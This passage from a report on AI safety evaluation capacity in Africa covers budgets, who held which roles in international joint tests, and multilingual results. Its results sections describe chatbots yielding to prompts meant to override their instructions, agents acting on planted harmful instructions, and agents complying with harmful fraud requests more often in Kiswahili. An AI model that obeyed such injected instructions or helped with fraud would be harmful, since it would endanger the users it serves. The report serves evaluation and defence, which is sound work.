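The standard statistic on this subject comes from the title of a guest post that Tsado and Lee wrote for UNDP's website in November 2024. Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which promotes AI in Africa, and Lee founded Zindi, a network of African data scientists. Their figure comes from an earlier analysis of 11,000 Zindi members, whose date they do not give. One per cent had GPUs at work, and another 4 per cent paid for cloud GPUs, usually with credits or investors' money. The remaining 95 per cent used ordinary laptops or a free Google service.

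These data show what Zindi's members used, not what they needed, and a student learning to code may not need a GPU at all. The members may not represent everyone who works on AI in Africa. The authors also had an interest in the result, since they were asking donors to invest in African computing.

Later versions dropped these details. UNDP's *Time for Africa to lead the global AI revolution* applies the 5 per cent to "African AI innovators", and the World Economic Forum (2025) applies it to innovators with "reliable access to advanced compute". Neither passage offers new data, so neither should count as confirmation.

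The figure is even weaker evidence about evaluation, because its source is mainly about training models. Querying a released model takes only a laptop, an internet connection and a paid account. A shortage of local GPUs therefore matters mainly when a team needs to examine a model's internals, or when the law forbids sending patients' records abroad.

### A year's budget for a team of eight

Suppose a team in a lower-middle-income country tests twelve newly released models a year in three languages, using 2,000 prompts in each language, or 6,000 in total. For comparison, the international network's multilingual exercise used just over 6,000 prompts in total for ten languages.

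| Item | Assumption | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Eight people at an average of $30,000, including taxes and benefits | Assumed | $240,000 |
| Office, equipment, legal advice and travel | A quarter of staff costs | Assumed | $60,000 |
| Translation | Four times IrokoBench's South African rate, to allow for longer prompts and a second check | Measured rate; assumed multiple | $12,900 |
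| Native speakers' checks | 1,200 judgements per model at $1 each | Assumed | $14,400 |
| Model queries and automated grading | Half the models at a high price, half at a low one | Published prices; assumed quantities | $54,700 |
| Rented GPUs | 1,000 hours at $2.50 | Hugging Face's price; assumed hours | $2,500 |
| **Total** | | | **$384,500** |

The cost of queries can be estimated by assuming that each model answers every prompt five times, and that in English a prompt would take 200 tokens and its answer 800. Multiplying by 2.4, close to the Yoruba figure, gives 72 million tokens per model. Hugging Face lists prices per million tokens of $15 for input and $75 for output for Claude Opus 4.1, and $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models are now old, but their prices give a useful range. If using a second model to grade the answers costs the same again, each release costs about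 $9,070 at the high prices and $49 at the low ones.

The total changes as follows with the prices and the number of releases:

| Releases tested | All at the low price | Half at each price | All at the high price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $320,000 | $338,000 | $357,000 |
| 12 | $330,000 | $385,000 | $439,000 |
| 24 | $345,000 | $454,000 | $562,000 |

Salaries affect the total more than most of these changes do. If office costs stay at a quarter of pay, the middle estimate falls to about $235,000 with average pay of $15,000 and rises to about $685,000 with average pay of $60,000. The extra tokens for local languages account for about $32,000 of the middle estimate. If all three languages needed as many tokens as Amharic, the total would be about $485,000.

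The least certain assumption is the length of the answers. Some models write long chains of reasoning before they reply, and customers pay for those tokens too. Answers ten times as long would raise the total to about $854,000, though asking each question once instead of five times would bring it back to about $435,000. A team would have to measure answer length in a small trial before asking for funding.

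### When cost is the obstacle

Cost is a poor explanation for the lack of one-off tests of released models in widely spoken languages. A university group that already pays its staff could translate 1,000 short questions and test several cheap models on them for well under $1,000. Small speech and image models can be just as cheap to test when the data already exist.

Even at $385,000 a year, a permanent team would cost less than 1 per cent of the UK institute's budget. An aid agency or development bank could afford that, but a group that relies on small grants and free credits could not.

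The cost of agent tests falls in between. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 to run one agent on eight existing benchmarks, so the eight-person team could afford to do this for every release. Repeating each run eight times would cost about $77,000 a year.

Cost is a barrier to testing the newest models thoroughly. Running the Erdős benchmark on all twelve models could cost as much as the team's entire payroll. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* suggests that timely and thorough testing of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. Expert baselines and red-teaming would add to that.

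Poorer teams can still use some of the evaluation results that richer teams paid for. Kapoor and colleagues published the full logs of their $40,000 study, so anyone can search them for failures without paying to run the agents again. But researchers can't tell from logs of English-language tasks how the same agent would handle a request in Hausa.

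## Records of who did what in shared evaluations

A team that can't afford to run its own test can still join someone else's. The ten members of the international network held three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025 and divided the work. Eight of them ran models in at least one exercise, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada doing so.

Adan and colleagues studied these exercises together with twelve African evaluation projects. They conclude that African evaluators often supply data, language skills and test questions while other institutions control the rules and the equipment. The published records support this account of who did what, but they are much weaker evidence of why, because they don't show how the institutes agreed on their roles.

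### Design authority and infrastructure authority

Adan and colleagues call their framework PAAI, after the four things they examine in each evaluation:

- **Power:** Who decides what to test and how, and who controls the resources?
- **Access:** On what terms can the evaluator use those resources, and for how long?
- **Adequacy:** Is the test rigorous, and does it suit the place where people use the system?
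- **Independence:** Can the evaluator choose what to test, publish the results and keep testing without anyone else's approval?

Power over an evaluation can be divided into two parts. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access the evaluation depends on. An evaluator can have either without the other.

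Design authority also comes in degrees. An institute has "framework authority", in Adan and colleagues' term, if it defines the harms, writes the scoring rules and leads the analysis. An institute that adds tasks, data or a language under someone else's rules has only content authority. It can write good questions about local fraud and still have to grade the answers by a definition that doesn't fit local conditions.

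The two parts of power combine into four arrangements:

- **Extractive collaboration:** Outsiders control the resources and most or all of the design, while local people contribute data or labour. In the Barcelona ultrasound study, ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for collecting images, but none had a documented role in the design or analysis.
- **Dependent innovation:** A local team designs the evaluation but needs somebody else's resources to run it. Masakhane designed Uhura this way and ran it on companies' online services.
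- **Constrained independence:** A local team designs the evaluation and controls at least some of the resources, but has too little money to expand or continue. Sunbird AI's speech study is an example.
- **Execution without design:** A team runs tests that others designed, as the EU's AI Office did in July 2025.

The word "extractive" is harsher than the evidence supports, because the category records only who held which role. A project can fall into it even if every participant was happy with the arrangement. Adan and colleagues record credit separately because co-authorship doesn't give an institute the means to run a test.

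### The twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, policy reports and public code repositories for African evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept twelve projects. Three researchers coded each project separately and then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. They don't report how often they disagreed at first, so it is hard to tell how much the results depend on judgement.

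This report has already mentioned all but four of the projects. AfroBench, another Masakhane project, combines 22 datasets covering 64 African languages. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Google used published literature to test medical models on herbal remedies from ten African countries. Their paper had no authors from African institutions. Kenyan authors at Qhala criticised HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, for neglecting tropical diseases and relying on Western clinical assumptions. A team led from Rwanda reviewed studies of AI in African universities. Neither of these last two teams ran any models.

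| Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence of African evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual joint test (Kenya's part) | Outsiders | Outsiders | None |
| Agentic joint test (Kenya's part) | Shared | Outsiders | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech medical study; Barcelona ultrasound study | Outsiders | Outsiders | Not assessed |
| Uhura; AfroBench; IrokoBench | African team | Outsiders | Partial |
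| Qhala critique; Rwandan review | African team | None used | In the written analysis only |
| InkubaLM | African team | Shared | Partial |
| Sunbird AI; SAfriSenti | African team | African team | High |

Adan and colleagues' main finding is that design authority alone never gave a team more than partial independence. They acknowledge that their definitions partly build in the link between infrastructure and independence, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Their coding rules make the finding almost inevitable, because a team without infrastructure authority could not reach the top score. A project scores "partial" if the team controls the design and publication but depends on infrastructure that somebody can withdraw, and "high" only if the team also controls the running of the test.

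In the table, African teams led the design of eight of the twelve projects but controlled the resources in only two of those eight. This suggests that African-controlled resources for running evaluations are scarcer than African-designed evaluations. But twelve projects are too few to estimate how common each arrangement is, and Adan and colleagues don't claim that their sample is representative.

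A score of "high" is also a weak indicator of whether a team can continue its work. Sunbird and the SAfriSenti team were free to test what they wanted and publish what they found, but neither had secured the means to keep testing new models.

The study has no comparison group of projects in rich countries, where university researchers also rely on grants and company credits, and many might score no better than "partial". Adan and colleagues plan to apply the framework to evaluators in high-income countries. Until someone does, the twelve projects can show that African evaluators depend on outsiders, but not that they do so more than a typical university group elsewhere.

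### How the joint tests worked

In the November 2024 pilot, the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested one open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three benchmarks. The report acknowledges "input" from other members without naming them.

The second exercise, in February 2025, had a multilingual part and a cybersecurity part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual part. The organisers chose 699 English prompts from existing datasets, 48 from a Japanese research centre and the rest from Meta and the benchmark developer MLCommons. The institutes translated the prompts into nine other languages or checked machine translations. Singapore ran two open-weight models in all ten languages, wrote the guide for human graders and built a tool to calculate the scores. Each institute graded the answers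 in one to three languages. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, to check whether a different computing setup changed the results.

In the third exercise, in July 2025, the institutes tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes translated its 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools into eight languages, and Singapore again ran the main tests and supplied the grading guides. The UK led the cybersecurity part, for which the UK, the EU and Australia each tested two open models. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that three members ran the cybersecurity tests. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results.

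Adan and colleagues coded the role of every institute in every exercise. This produced 29 records, because the United States did not take part in the third exercise. Seven records contain no information about the institute's role, because the pilot report describes only the three leaders' work.

| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
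| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | No runs recorded | Did not take part |
| Japan | Role unknown | Led, ran models | No runs recorded |
| Australia | Role unknown | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | Role unknown | No runs recorded | Ran models |
| South Korea | Role unknown | No runs recorded | Ran models |
| European Union | Role unknown | No runs recorded | Ran models |
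| Canada | Role unknown | No runs recorded | No runs recorded |
| Kenya | Role unknown | No runs recorded | No runs recorded |

As Adan and colleagues point out, the leaders ran models in every exercise, though this depends partly on who counts as a leader. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Japan as a third leader of the July 2025 exercise, but there is no record of Japan running models that time. Seah and colleagues, whose account is more detailed, name only Singapore and the UK. The department's page on the February exercise, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), names the same three countries, so the department may have reused the wording for July.

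The roles also leave out some influence. The United States had no part in the July exercise, but its centre helped determine how the test worked, because the institutes used the centre's version of Cybench, one of the two cybersecurity benchmarks.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science seems to have run no later joint exercise. Adan and colleagues had found none by October 2026, and UK AISI's account of the network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul mentions none. At that meeting, members completed written guidance and planned more, particularly on agents. That first guide covers existing tests but not how to build new ones. It could help an outside team learn to run other people's evaluations.

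### What Kenya contributed

Kenya's role grew between the exercises. In February 2025 its staff graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili analysis. In July they also wrote the ten fraud tasks and the simulated tools an agent would need to attempt them, and helped to analyse the cybersecurity tests. Both reports list Kenyan staff as co-authors.

Kenya's ten tasks are about 6 per cent of the 156, but they appear to be the only ones that an institute wrote from scratch for the exercise. Adan and colleagues count France's as the only other institute outside the leaders that contributed new tasks, but Seah and colleagues list the French contribution as 13 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing public test environment.

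Four institutes, those of Australia, France, South Korea and Kenya, helped to design the July exercise but did not lead it. Of these, only Kenya's has no recorded model runs. The French team noticed that the instructions for the automated grader included a question that was unnecessary because the organisers already knew the answer. It wrote new instructions and tested them by running the whole benchmark on a model that it hosted itself. A team that only receives results can suggest such a change but has to ask somebody else to test it.

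The people who run a test are also the first to see its faults. Some of the simulated tools did not behave like real software, and the organisers corrected several after trial runs. A task writer who could see where an agent had trouble using a tool would learn much more about writing the next task than one who received a spreadsheet of finished answers.

Kenya had some control over the scoring. In both exercises, the published safety scores came from human graders rather than automated ones, so the Kenyan graders had the final say on individual Kiswahili answers, although they had to use Singapore's criteria. Discussions among the institutes in the February exercise also changed those criteria, adding a "not applicable" category for answers that were neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe.

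Adan and colleagues note that in July 2025 the automated graders were least reliable on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the languages of people with little control over the tools. They do not say that the lack of control caused the errors. The February exercise is another reason not to assume so, because the automated grader's judgments differed from people's most often in Japanese, although Japan had co-led the exercise and run its own tests.

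### Why a missing record is weak evidence

Canada's record looks much like Kenya's. Its staff worked on Cantonese and Farsi in February and Farsi again in July, and wrote the analyses for those languages. They also helped analyse the cybersecurity tests, but they have no recorded model runs. Canada is rich, and its institute could almost certainly have paid for a small test, so national income alone doesn't explain who ran models.

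Other institutes' roles changed within five months. France, South Korea and the EU have no recorded runs in February 2025, but all three ran models in July. Japan ran models in February but has no recorded runs in July. These institutes probably took different jobs each time, rather than gaining or losing the ability to run models so quickly.

Kenya may also have chosen its role. An institute with four credited contributors might reasonably have spent their time on tasks that nobody else could write. It might equally have wanted to run models but lacked the computers or engineers. The reports don't show which is true, and they may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Adan and colleagues likewise note that an activity that was "not documented" could still have happened. They plan to interview participants about how the institutes negotiated their roles.

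The test was small, so a shortage of computing power is doubtful as the only explanation. Running all 156 tasks once in Kiswahili on both agents would have taken 312 attempts, a small job compared with a frontier evaluation. Singapore's testing software, Moonshot, is free. A shortage of engineers seems more plausible, as does a decision to run everything in one place.

### The case for dividing the work

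When a single institute runs a shared test, it can use the same computers, software settings and code for every language. If ten institutes each ran a model in their own language, a difference between the Kiswahili and Korean results might come from the computers, the settings or a mistake in somebody's code. With one institute running the test, the other nine also don't have to build the same system, which leaves them more time for translating and grading.

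This arrangement lets each country do what it does best. Kenya's institute has Kiswahili speakers who understand local fraud, and Singapore's has a working test platform. *AI Safety Institutes*, the essay on the OECD's site, suggested in 2024 that evaluation might be more efficient if countries specialised by region or subject. Seah and colleagues say the institutes split up the cybersecurity analysis for the same reason. Sumaya Nur Adan, the lead author of the PAAI study, also co-wrote *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), which advises the network to choose work that suits the institutes' strengths and to favour work that its members can do better together than alone.

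Adan and colleagues accept that collaboration is necessary, but they want it to build each participant's own capacity instead of replacing it. They worry about what happens after the exercise. Suppose a developer updates a model and Kenya's government wants to know within a month whether people can now use it for fraud in Kiswahili. If Kenya can't run the test, it has to wait until Singapore has time and agrees that the question is worth asking. Dividing the work is efficient for one shared test, but it leaves Kenya without a quick way to repeat its part.

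They propose five conditions that anyone can check against an exercise's published records:

- Each participant leads at least one category of harm or group of tasks, including the scoring.
- Each has direct access to the models and computing power.
- The organisers put the terms of access in writing and make them last several years.
- The tasks reflect risks in the participants' countries, and the organisers check the automated graders in every language.
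- Participants may publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped to build.

They judged that Kenya's part in the July 2025 exercise did not meet the condition on direct access and partly met three others. The remaining condition, on the terms of access, can't be judged from public documents.

Kenya needs a formal right to repeat some tests more than others. The models tested in February were open-weight, and the organisers put the prompts and scoring methods in Moonshot's public repository, so Kenya could repeat the Kiswahili part without asking anyone if it had the staff and computers. Repeating the July test from the published report would be much harder, because Seah and colleagues identify the models only by letters.

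The network could also combine both approaches at little extra cost. A lead institute could run the main test to keep the results comparable, and each participant could then repeat the test in its own language on its own equipment. Japan and Australia did this in February 2025. If Kenya had done the same, it would have gained practice, and the records would show whether it could run the test.

### The AEF-1 standard

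Adan and colleagues also compare the African projects with AEF-1, a standard for independent third-party evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. As they summarise it, a credible evaluation needs the following:

- **Access:** The evaluator can at least ask the model whatever it likes, and ideally can examine its internal workings.
- **Computing power:** There is enough for the evaluator to explore, revise its tests and run them again.
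- **Time:** The evaluator can do a thorough job before the deadline.
- **Analytic autonomy:** The evaluator decides what to examine, which methods to use and how to present the findings.
- **Transparency:** The evaluator explains its methods.

Eight of the twelve projects had an African evaluator and ran models, but none of the eight documents all the conditions for its African participants. Adan and colleagues concede that few academic evaluations anywhere would do better. The standard is also an imperfect fit, because it was written for outsiders who test a company's systems, and some of these teams were testing their own.

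These efforts fell short for different reasons. Sunbird and SAfriSenti came closest but were short of money. Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench relied on companies that had made no lasting commitment to provide access. In the joint tests, Kenya had neither direct access to the models nor freedom to decide how to analyse the results. A larger grant could solve Sunbird's problem, but solving Kenya's would also require the lead institutes to share the work differently.

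Even well-funded evaluators may struggle with some of the conditions. The UK's institute and Apollo had a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which probably would not count as enough time. A poorer team might have months to study a released model but only enough credits to test it once.

AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. It can help a reader decide whether to trust a particular result, but it is little help to a funder who wants to know whether anyone will test the next version, because a team could meet every condition and still close soon after publishing its report.

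### Who sets the rules

The PAAI study ends with three policy propositions. One is that giving people access without control can keep them dependent, which is the reasoning behind the conditions for joint tests. Another is that evaluators in poorer countries should help write an evaluation's rules as well as its questions. The third concerns project funding.

Outsiders often define what counts as harm or good performance. Kenya wrote its own fraud tasks but used other people's scoring methods. Qhala proposed a medical benchmark based on Kenyan, South African and World Health Organization guidelines but did not build or run it. A model could score well on HealthBench and still give poor advice about a disease that American doctors rarely see.

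Control over the rules doesn't guarantee local questions, however. African researchers led Uhura and AfroBench but still chose to translate or adapt many English tests. Adan and colleagues attribute the borrowed content to a lack of authority, but it may equally be due to a lack of money and time. If so, funding to write questions would help these teams more than a say in the design.

If every country set its own rules, the results would be harder to compare. An exercise could limit this by using the same tasks and scoring everywhere and adding a section that each participant designs and grades itself. Kenya could then decide what counts as fraud in its own section without changing the scores for Korean or French.

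### Project funding and repeated tests

Adan and colleagues argue that project funding can't sustain monitoring. An evaluator has to repeat a test after each important change to the model, but a team whose project has ended must first apply again for money and access. Whoever reviews that application then decides whether anyone repeats the test.

The twelve projects all ran on temporary resources, which fits this account. None documents all three things that Adan and colleagues consider necessary: dedicated computing power, a permanent team and a mandate to test AI systems for several years. According to public records, Kenya's institute lacks only the computing power.

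The twelve projects are good evidence that published African evaluations rely on temporary resources, but they don't rule out permanent teams that nobody has written about. Adan and colleagues searched for published projects, which usually have an end date. A permanent team that tests software inside a bank or ministry would probably publish nothing, so the search would miss it.

Short-term money has also supported more continuity than might be expected. Masakhane's researchers produced Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench on grants and credits that all ran out. The community survived because its members had other jobs and kept finding new support. AfroBench has a public leaderboard and a smaller version that other people can run cheaply, so its usefulness doesn't depend entirely on the original team. But checking the same system year after year is different from building new benchmarks, and there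 is no record of secure funding for such repeated checks.

Project funding is poorly suited to monitoring, partly because grant-makers and journals usually prefer something new. A team that applies for money to repeat last year's test on this year's model may struggle to compete. Repeating a test is also most valuable at times nobody can predict, such as the week after a developer changes a model. A team with permanent staff could start at once, but one that had to apply for credits might wait months for an answer.

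Permanent institutions do not guarantee regular testing either. The network's members are mostly permanent public bodies, and several have large budgets, but they ran the multilingual joint test once, on models that were already public in February 2025, and have not published a repeat on newer ones. A funder who wants regular testing in Kiswahili would need to pay for it specifically and require a schedule and published results, because a general grant to an institute could easily go to other work.

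Adan and colleagues recommend that international bodies and governments give African institutions multi-year funding, dedicated computing power and the authority to choose their own priorities. They also ask AI developers and cloud companies for renewable multi-year access, including to a model's internals when a test requires it. For Kenya, which already has an institute, the cheapest useful step might be an engineer, a modest computing budget and permission to run its own part of the next joint test.

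## Test results in languages with few evaluators

Two chatbots that the international network tested in February 2025 were slightly less safe in most other languages than in English. Two AI agents that it tested in July were much worse at refusing plainly harmful requests in Kiswahili. The automated graders also made more mistakes in some languages, so a team without native speakers could miss a safety gap or report one that doesn't exist. But the tests don't show that a shortage of local evaluators made the models less safe. Some of the weakest results were in Japanese and Korean, even though Japan and South Korea both have AI safety institutes.

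### Chatbots in ten languages

Vij and colleagues report results for Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models from 2024. Of the 699 prompts, 251 were attempts to make the model ignore its instructions and 148 concerned private information. The rest covered violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, with 100 prompts each. Native speakers marked an answer as acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. They recorded refusals separately, because a model can answer a risky question safely without refusing.

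The models are identified only as A and B in the results. On average across the languages, 85.1 per cent of Model A's answers and 73.7 per cent of Model B's were acceptable. The results for every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result.

Within these averages, results differed widely between harms. Both models were weakest against attempts to override their instructions, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time. The overall gap between French and English was about one percentage point, but the models did 8 to 10 points worse in French on attempts to override instructions and 6 to 8 points better on one set of privacy questions. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, Model A's English result was about 8 per cent below its best result in another language, and Model B's was about 14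 per cent below.

In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 points in a single category, about twice the largest overall gap between English and any other language. A Kenyan ministry choosing between the models would need Kiswahili results, because English results could be a poor guide to performance in Kiswahili.

Some answers in low-resource languages were safe only because they were useless, such as the Telugu answers that the grader found too garbled to do any harm. One model answered more than 75 per cent of the Telugu prompts in English, so its Telugu score mostly reflects its English answers. The Farsi and Cantonese teams translated only some of the prompts and left out the hardest ones, which tried to override instructions. Comparing their totals directly with Kiswahili's would therefore make Farsi and Cantonese look safer than they are.

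### Agents and harmful requests

In the July exercise, an agent could pass a task in three ways: by refusing a harmful request, by not acting on a harmful instruction planted in material it read, or by completing a harmless task safely. It failed if it refused a harmless task or could not carry it out. The overall pass rate therefore measures competence as well as safety. Seah and colleagues give these rates for the 156 tasks:

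| Language | Model A (larger, closed) | Model B (smaller, open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57–60% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% |

(The institutes' chapters give slightly different English figures for Model A.)

Kiswahili has a serious weakness that its respectable overall rate in this table hides. The next table separates the three kinds of task. Its English figures come from the Japanese team and its Kiswahili figures from the Kenyan team. It combines the two kinds of harm, fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

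| Kind of task | Number | Model A, English | Model A, Kiswahili | Model B, English | Model B, Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful request | 93 | 49% | 33% | 33% | 13% |
| Harmless request, harmful instruction planted in the material | 38 | 66% | 79% | 8% | 32% |
| Harmless request that needs care | 25 | 68% | 72% | 28% | 28% |

Both agents were much worse in Kiswahili at refusing harmful requests, but they did better when the harm came from a planted instruction, which partly offset the worse results in the overall rate. The exact percentages are uncertain because different people graded the two languages and each test ran only once. Even so, a drop from 33 to 13 per cent on 93 tasks is probably too large to be due to chance.

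The Farsi results suggest why the agents might do better with planted instructions. Model B was also harder to mislead in Farsi than in English, and both agents far more often failed to use their tools in Farsi. The Canadian team that graded the answers concluded that the agents were less able to follow the harmful instruction in Farsi, not more careful. It expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. If so, a reassuring result in a low-resource language could be out of date as soon as a better model appears.

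Weak safeguards may be fairly cheap to strengthen. The same team ran the Farsi prompts through Granite Guardian, a small model that screens requests before they reach the main model. The filter flagged every fraud prompt and 96.5 per cent of those about sensitive information. The team doesn't report how many harmless Farsi requests it would block, which a bank or clinic would need to know before using it.

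### How an automated grader can distort the results

Seah and colleagues used two language models as graders and compared their verdicts with people's. Depending on the language, the larger grader disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of the tasks and the smaller one on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The developer of the smaller grader says the model supports only English.

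| Language | Larger grader, fraud | Larger grader, leaks | Smaller grader, fraud | Smaller grader, leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 10% | 20% | 14% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 25% | 44% | 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% | 45% | 38% | 45% |

The English and French rates were very similar. The Hindi figures for the smaller grader were higher than the overall maximum of 41 per cent, perhaps because the Hindi team also counted finer disagreements, such as whether an agent had completed a harmful task or only begun it.

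A disagreement rate doesn't show whether the grader makes a chatbot look safer or more dangerous in a given language. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers in English and 100 in Kiswahili, and the grader grades all the English answers correctly.

- **A hidden gap:** 10 English answers and 20 Kiswahili answers are unsafe. The grader catches only half of the unsafe Kiswahili answers, so it reports 10 in each language.
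- **An invented gap:** 10 answers in each language are unsafe. The grader catches them all but also flags 10 safe Kiswahili answers, so it reports 10 in English and 20 in Kiswahili.

In both cases the grader disagrees with people on exactly 10 per cent of the Kiswahili answers.

In the February exercise, the automated grader missed many of the Japanese answers that people judged harmful. The human graders found 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable. The automated grader flagged 41 of these and no others, which gave an unsafe share of 10 per cent instead of 20. For the other model, it flagged only 11 of the 30 answers that people found unacceptable.

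Even so, it agreed with people on 95 per cent of that second model's answers, because nearly all of them were safe. A grader that called every answer safe would have scored 92.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa is more informative here because it allows for agreement by chance. Kappa is (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the second Japanese model it is about 0.52, much less impressive than 95 per cent. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares how open-weight models refuse requests in English and Somali, reports kappa alongside simple agreement because its grader sorts answers into categories.

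An automated grader can even reverse a comparison between languages. On the harmless agent tasks that needed care, people passed Model B slightly more often in Japanese (35 per cent) than in English (28 per cent). The larger automated grader passed it far more often in English (72 per cent) than in Japanese (48 per cent). There were only about 25 tasks in each language, but a team that relied on the grader would have wrongly concluded that the agent did better on them in English.

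*AfriGuard* (2026) gives a more recent example from ten African languages. When measured with a standard evaluator, models appeared to refuse few unsafe prompts in most of these languages (Amharic and Swahili were among the exceptions) and more of the same prompts in English. Refusal rates in the African languages were higher when measured with the project's own evaluator. One likely reason is that it can process longer texts, whereas the standard evaluator may have cut off some answers. Part of the apparent gap between English and the African languages therefore probably came from the standard evaluator.

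Many of the graders' mistakes are about language. The February grader missed refusals in Farsi unless they came at the very beginning of the answer, and Farsi speakers often consider a blunt refusal rude. In Kiswahili, it failed to recognise an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal. In several languages, it accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help.

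A team can correct for these errors if native speakers check a sample of the answers. If *p* is the true share of unsafe answers, *s* the share of those that the grader catches and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, the grader will report an unsafe share of:

*r = ps + (1 − p)f*

The sample provides estimates of *s* and *f*, and rearranging the formula gives *p = (r − f) ÷ (s − f)*. For the first Japanese model, *s* is 0.51, *f* is 0 and *r* is 0.10, so *p* is about 0.20, which is correct. The team has to repeat the check for each language and probably for each model. On Kiswahili fraud tasks, the smaller grader's verdicts differed from people's on 22 per cent of Model A's results but 53 per cent of Model B's.

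Human graders also make mistakes. Four Korean graders often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. In February the graders could see the automated verdicts, which may have influenced them and made the automated grader look more accurate than it was. The organisers kept the verdicts separate in July, which could explain some of the rise in disagreement between human and automated verdicts, along with the harder tasks and different models. Kiswahili was not among the six languages with more than 5 per cent disagreement in February, but its rate in July was around 40 per cent.

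### Capability tests

A model sometimes does badly on safety tests because it handles the language poorly, which capability tests measure more directly. *AfroBench* (2023), the largest of the three African benchmarks that Masakhane's researchers built, covers 15 kinds of task, including translation, answering questions and mathematics. It found large gaps in performance between English and African languages on most tasks, and the gaps varied with the amount of text available in each language.

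*Uhura* (2024) tests models with school science questions for children aged 8 to 13, and with questions that check whether they repeat common misconceptions about subjects such as health, law and finance. A model that fails the science questions in Hausa probably shouldn't be used to explain medicines in Hausa, though passing them would be much weaker evidence that it could be.

The scores in these papers are out of date. Adelani and colleagues, for example, tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model that Google has replaced several times. In several languages, the model's score varied by more than ten points across five versions of the prompt, so a later model could appear to improve by that much merely because its testers found a better prompt.

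### Translated and local tests

A translated test allows a fair comparison between languages only if each question means the same thing in all of them. One English prompt in the February exercise was a request to "forge" handwriting. The Malay version used "menyalin" ("copy"), which made a suspicious request sound innocent. The difference between the English and Malay answers therefore had more to do with the translation than with the model's safeguards.

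Errors can also accumulate over successive translations. Some of the Telugu prompts were translated from Japanese into English and then into Telugu. They still contained Japanese names and schools, and the models misread some of the names. The Farsi test used formal language, but Farsi speakers often write to chatbots informally, so the results may not apply to ordinary conversations.

The law can also differ. The Cantonese team graded its answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had already expired, so a prompt meant to invite a copyright violation was a lawful request.

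A test written locally can avoid these problems and include dangers that a foreign author wouldn't think of. However, it has no English baseline unless somebody translates it. All the institutes translated Kenya's ten fraud tasks, and the Hindi version replaced Safaricom and its payment service M-Pesa with the Indian equivalents, Airtel and Airtel Money. The results were therefore comparable across languages. Ten tasks are too few for a reliable score, but the same method would work for a hundred.

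### Gaps in safety data

Developers use examples of harmful requests and good responses to train a model to behave safely, and evaluators use similar examples to test it. A model trained on few examples in a language can be less safe in that language, and the problem is harder to notice when evaluators also have few examples to test with.

*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes how developers often design safety filters for their models in English and test them in languages with plenty of data. People in poorer countries then use the same models in low-resource languages, or mix two languages in one sentence, as many people who speak both Hindi and English do. A filter can pass tests in English and Hindi and still fail when the two are mixed.

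*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) looks for gaps in safety training data by auditing the quality of the data in each language rather than counting datasets, because a large dataset may be badly translated or labelled. It argues that if poor translation and labelling cause the weaknesses in safety training, data quality will predict problems better than language alone. It also builds on earlier calls for dataset creators to document how they made their data. Without that documentation, a buyer can't tell whether a native speaker checked a dataset's Hausa examples.

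Researchers have built separate hate-speech datasets for African languages because general multilingual collections contain too little material in those languages. These datasets are useful, but they do not show whether a model will assist with fraud or give dangerous medical advice.

*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) sorts African languages into four levels of readiness for safety tests, based on how much of each language appears in training data, whether major AI systems support it, and how well models perform in it. Adding the most ready languages first makes sense because a safety score means little when the model barely understands the question, as the Telugu and Farsi results show. But this order would put the languages with the least data last, even if people already use chatbots in them.

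### Whether newer models have narrowed the gaps

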